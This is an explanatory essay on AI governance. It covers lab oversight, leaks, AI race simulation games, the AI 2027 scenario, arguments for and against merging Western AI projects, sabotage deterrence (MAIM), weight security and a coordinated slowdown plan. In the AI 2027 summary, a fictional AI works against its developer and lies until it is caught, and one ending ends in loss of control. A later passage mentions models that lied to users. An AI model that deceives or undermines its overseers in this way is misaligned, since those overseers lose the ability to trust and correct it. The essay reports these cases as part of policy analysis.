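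The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's oversight of Anthropic. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and regulators can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Six people also have to keep up with thousands of employees and with AI systems that now write most of the company's code.

Even with complete access, an evaluator couldn't establish whether a model is aligned, because no existing test can prove it. An evaluator can report that the company looked carefully and found no problems, or that it ignored a warning. The second report is more conclusive, so embedded evaluators are probably better at exposing a careless project than at certifying a safe one.

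### Leaks and whistleblowers

People outside these companies also learn about them from staff who talk without permission. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Such agreements are another reason to distrust the public record, because the people who know most about a laboratory may have promised not to describe its faults.

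In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and copied details about its technology, but not the models. The company told its employees but not the public. Aschenbrenner, then an employee, warned the board that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI dismissed him the following year and said he had leaked information. He thought the dismissal was political. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later, so other laboratories may have had similar incidents that nobody has revealed.

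*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post, proposed using the fear of leaks to slow down dangerous AI projects. ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI.) It followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure of secret surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Under the proposal, AI researchers would publicly pledge to fight unsafe AGI "in whatever way I can", if necessary by telling the public. The main aim was to make the leaders of secret projects distrust their own staff, though leaks would also be welcome. After Snowden, the NSA required two people to be present whenever anyone opened sensitive files. Such rules slow all work, and strict vetting turns away good recruits.

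One reader objected that employers would hire people who hadn't signed. Suppose 20 out of 100 qualified researchers care enough about safety to take the pledge. A military project could reject all 20 and still fill its posts. The pledge relied on having people worried about safety inside the project, and it would have kept all of them out. The reply was that the pledge could work if nearly every leading researcher signed, or if concern about safety became so normal in the field that employers couldn't avoid it.

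Other readers pointed out that careful projects have secrets too, and that a leak might only lead a government to speed up its project and hide it better. An idealist like Klaus Fuchs might give the weights of the world's most careful project to its most reckless competitor. One reader suggested that people who would never work on AGI could pledge money to whistleblowers who lost their jobs, which avoids the hiring problem.

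Another reader doubted that project leaders had much to fear from leaks. About five million Americans had security clearances, and the reader could think of only ten or twenty leaks for ethical reasons in two decades. AI companies seem to leak much more, since Mills found more than two dozen sources for one article. The numbers aren't really comparable, because officials also talk to reporters without handing over documents. But AI employees usually risk their jobs and shares rather than prison, and many have friends at rival companies. A government that took over an AI laboratory could make leaking much more dangerous, but its leaders would lose some of the warnings they now get from the press.

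AI employees can also object without leaking anything. MIRI mentions that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown. They could object openly because everybody already knew what their companies were trying to build. In a project as secret as Los Alamos, an employee who publicly called for a slowdown would reveal that the project existed.

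## Scenario exercises and expert assessments of how rivals would react

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival's single project to build superintelligence, so researchers rely on informed judgement to anticipate the response. They ask people to play governments and companies in a game, write detailed stories of the coming years, or list the effects of merging AI projects and estimate their combined effect.

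None of these methods measures how likely a rival is to react in a particular way. If the weaker side attacked in ten of 40 games, that would not mean a real attack had a 25 per cent chance, because players risk nothing and designers choose the rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) recommends role-play for finding critical decisions and gaps in research. It also cites role-play's good forecasting record in fields such as business and politics, but those fields have many past cases to learn from.

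### Forty-three games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its own choices secret afterwards. A facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game is roughly AGI, and when a team deploys it, a final roll usually decides whether it is safe.

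In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing its AI. The facilitators think a real runner-up would also feel justified in attacking, because it would see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. They came to think that whenever one AI system was going to dominate, an earlier treaty protecting each state's independence was critical to a good outcome.

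Theft was one of the most common events. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, and players who had neglected security could lose their whole advantage in a single turn. Partly because of theft, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team accepted, although many players knew a lot about AI risk. Players did sometimes agree to pause earlier, before anyone had an AI ready to deploy, and those games tended to end better. The game may exaggerate the pressure to deploy, since a team that waits might never get another turn. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that a secluded project would use its lead to be careful, because it would have to stop at about the point where no team did.

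Near the end of the games, governments often tried to take over AI companies or form partnerships with them. Nationalisation worked best when the countries also had an agreement to cooperate, but this happened in only a few games, and secret cheating could still break the agreement. American partnerships usually let the company decide when to deploy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise governments to study nationalisation early, with safeguards, so they don't have to improvise it in a crisis.

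The designers built some of these patterns into the rules. The rules made companies race ahead unless governments acted, and required American players who wanted to nationalise a company to pass extra checks representing Congress or the courts. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. They tended to portray China as careful about AI safety, but this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. The three facilitators had also helped to design the game and write the study, and written records were available for only 17 of the 43 games.

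### A merger in *AI 2027*

A written scenario can follow one chain of events in more detail than a game that lasts an afternoon. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, scrapping drafts and starting again until the story seemed plausible. After finishing one ending, they wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point.

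In the scenario AI 2027, China is the first to create a secluded centre. In 2026 it has only about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, so it brings its best researchers together in a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, also becomes secretive. By early 2027 only about 200 of its staff and 50 officials officially know what its best model can do, and just ten of those 200 work on alignment. Chinese spies also know, so the secrecy mainly keeps this information from the public and America's allies. In February, China steals the model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because the Chinese centre has cut itself off from outside networks.

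By October, OpenBrain's safety team suspects that its newest AI is working against the company, and China is two months behind. In one ending, a committee of executives and officials votes six to four to keep using the AI, and humanity loses control. In the other, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who increase its alignment expertise fivefold. They catch the AI lying and shut it down, but OpenBrain loses its lead by going back to a safer design.

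The merger happens only then, when the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for its Chinese rival. So the merger makes up for time OpenBrain has already spent on safety, and the safety work succeeds because the company brings more people into it. The merger also frightens China, which considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a treaty and a joint international project, but at first they agree on nothing. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not recommending this ending.

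OpenBrain starts the story three to nine months ahead of its competitors. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and tells a version in which two American rivals are only one month behind. If OpenBrain spent October on a safer design, it could then lose its lead to an American rival before China had caught up. A president who wanted to give the leading company time would have to merge the companies before the safety problem appeared, when there would be much less evidence to justify a merger.

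### One Western project or several?

The fullest assessment of such a merger is Forethought's note on a single Western project, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They reason that the further ahead the United States is, the less it needs to race, because it can slow down later. Speeding up now could therefore make a pause possible at the most dangerous stage. Pooling American computers might create that lead unless China did the same. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find a pause hard to defend politically, however large its lead.

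They also think competition between Western companies may do less harm than it seems to. Regulators can restrain it, and companies that want to look responsible may publish safety research and expose flaws in each other's systems.

Concentration of power worries Davidson and Hadshar more, partly for the reasons that Davidson and colleagues give in their report on coups. A single project also wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. Its rules could require it to share access, but those rules would be easier to reverse than competition. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop an enormously powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances, and they haven't seen a convincing answer. This is the main reason they tentatively conclude against centralising. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure either way, and that how well a project is designed matters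 more than whether there is one or several.

Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think alignment is to fail. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and admit that many others put it higher. The physicist Max Tegmark has called a race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects the winner to lose control of what it builds. Someone who agrees with him has less reason to worry about which humans end up in charge, but would also oppose a national project designed to win that race. A high estimate of the danger therefore isn't by itself a reason to favour a merger.

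Some people support planning for a merger because they think one will happen anyway, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. Rising training costs may reduce the number of developers, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that only one will remain. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the income and both make a profit. A government can also get what it needs for national security through contracts with several companies.

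### What readers objected to

In the LessWrong discussion of the note, one reader repeated the argument that every extra project is another chance to build an AI that nobody can control. Davidson replied that one good project could also save the others, either by finding and sharing a way to align powerful AI or by demonstrating that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would make everybody more careful.

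The reader estimated that a shared solution had a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully reducing the risk and that a convincing demonstration had a 30 per cent chance, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. The reader later had even less faith in competition on safety, after several companies released models that lied to users and customers used them anyway. A defender of having several projects agreed and had also become more worried about racing, but still thought that two projects would probably be better than one or six.

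John Wentworth thought the note had missed the main point, that centralisation would probably slow AI progress enormously, which anyone who wants more time for alignment would count as an advantage. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many groups made quick progress in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after the field concentrated its money on one type of reactor. Another reader answered that fusion couldn't advance without better magnets and materials, and that this difficulty had probably caused the centralisation. One of the note's authors accepted that a slowdown could help but didn't want bureaucracy to be the cause, because it would also make the safety work less competent.

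Davidson and Hadshar argued that a single project would give China a stronger motive to steal its weights. A reader suspected that this was only because a merged project would be more advanced at any given date, and said that equally capable weights would be worth just as much to a thief whoever owned them. Davidson and Hadshar replied that if the United States put all its resources into one project, Chinese leaders would take this as a sign that AGI was decisive and that the Americans meant to dominate.

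This is plausible, although Stalin knew of the American project from his spies and still made his own bomb the highest priority only after Hiroshima. A modern government might react sooner because it can learn from that history.

Readers also asked why there shouldn't be one project for the whole world. The authors thought the case for joining the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, since the US government can regulate its own companies but not China's. However, they thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree. A joint project would also lose most of the security benefits, and each country might secretly pass what it learned to its own project.

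### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in March 2025 that an American push for superintelligence could backfire. They expect rivals to sabotage any open bid for dominance. A state that rushes may lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate them. Since either result threatens their survival, the others have good reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could secretly disrupt its training runs, or physically attack its data centres if that didn't work. A government that expects this should see little point in trying for a monopoly. The three call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

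Sabotaging a rival's AI project is harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A country can hardly miss a nuclear attack, and during the Cold War each superpower had enough protected weapons to retaliate afterwards. A country planning sabotage has to act before the rival's AI becomes powerful, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. If it acts too early, it may start a conflict over a harmless model, but if it waits too long, the AI may already be good enough at computer security to defend itself.

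Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine American cyberattacks slowing the secluded Chinese centre by about 25 per cent at first and 40 per cent later. Twelve months of work would then take 16 months, or 20 with the stronger attacks. In Intelligence Rising, too, disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it. These are guesses and game results, but they illustrate how a project could finish despite constant attack. Bombing its data centres would delay it longer but risk a war between nuclear powers.

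Seclusion makes such a stalemate less stable. Rivals that can't see what a project is doing may attack a harmless training run or miss a dangerous one. If the project's leaders believe they can hide it completely, the threat of sabotage won't deter them. A project that wanted to avoid sabotage would have a reason to admit foreign inspectors, at least to check how much computing power it was using.

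MIRI's governance researchers list war between great powers as one of four main ways AI development could end in catastrophe, along with loss of control, misuse by malicious groups and permanent authoritarian rule. A national project could reduce misuse by restricting access to the most capable models. But if it alarms rivals and concentrates power at home, it could make war and authoritarian rule more likely. Merging AI developers into one project also does nothing by itself to solve alignment.

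### Is one site easier to defend?

A rival that doesn't want to destroy a project may still try to steal from it. In 2024 the think tank RAND described five levels of security for model weights, and Kokotajlo and colleagues use these levels to track OpenBrain's defences. The company starts at the second level, which protects only against low-priority attacks by capable hackers. The third is meant to stop top criminal groups and disloyal insiders, and the fourth and fifth are meant to stop attacks by states. OpenBrain has reached the third level when China steals its model, and it reaches the higher levels several months after the theft.

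The simplest protection in the story would be to cut every fast connection to the data centres. OpenBrain can't do this completely, because its centres are spread across the country and have to exchange weights during training. A project with all its computers on one site could cut those connections, which is an advantage of physical seclusion.

A single site also gives a thief fewer targets. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note imagined a thief with a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. If the thief split the same effort among three projects and had a 33 per cent chance against each, the chance of robbing at least one would be about 70 per cent. To do as well as the single project, each of the three would have to keep its own risk below about 21 per cent. This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that the three models are equally worth stealing, but the company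 with the weakest security might have only the third-best model.

The authors replied that several projects don't have to be as secure as a single project, as long as they are all secure enough. They expected that the American government could protect two to five projects at RAND's fourth security level, and possibly at the fifth.

They also pointed out that a merged project might grow. In their example, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000. If one employee in a thousand is willing to spy, the three laboratories together would have 0.3 spies on average, and the national project would have one. Stricter vetting could offset this, but a project in a race would have to recruit quickly, and even wartime vetting missed the atomic spies.

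Putting everything in one place also makes accidents and attacks more damaging. If a fire, a power failure or a hidden software fault stopped the only project, no other could continue the work. In *AI 2027*, centralising makes the Chinese centre more secure but also makes it a single point of failure, so it has to work more cautiously and add internal safeguards.

Tight security would still not guarantee a lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that China has announced infrastructure investments of around $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, and says Chinese laboratories are serious contenders even without espionage. It therefore recommends that an American project balance security against speed, which is hard because many of the rules that stop spies also slow the research.

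The same report recommends controls like the nuclear chain of command so that no one person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The American chain of command is a poor model for this because the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. It is better at preventing unauthorised orders than at restraining the president.

### A slowdown instead of a merger

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. Like *AI 2027*, it is a detailed story, but it describes what the group wants to happen. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, American leaders realise that they can't control events while the race continues, because China would overtake them if they slowed down alone. The president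 therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China agrees.

The plan is nearly the opposite of a single secluded project. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and publish nearly everything about their work. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra decade as time to solve alignment and spread power widely while keeping the changes reversible. Like supporters of a secluded project, the group wants enough time to be careful, but it would get that time from an agreement instead of a lead.

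*Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to arms control, which would let each country take its time without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Both governments could see how all the important computers were being used. If the deal broke down, either could destroy the other's computers, but only by accepting the destruction of its own. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM. It improves on secret sabotage because both sides know about the threat in advance and can see whether the other is breaking the rules.

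However, the deal needs a way to settle ordinary disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor computing power but hardly explains how they would decide what to allow. Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a slightly larger model and American regulators think that is unsafe. Destroying both countries' data centres would be an absurd response, so the threat to do it wouldn't be credible, and the company might go ahead.

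A reader of the group's announcement objected that the plan leaves AI development with private companies, although many American voters dislike them and the government has legal powers to take them over. The reader doubted that politicians who believed superintelligence was coming would leave it in private hands, and thought those who didn't believe it would have no reason to make a deal with China. If that is right, the two governments might sign the treaty and then each nationalise its own companies. They would then have to inspect each other's state projects, and each would be more inclined to treat its own project's staff and computers as military secrets.
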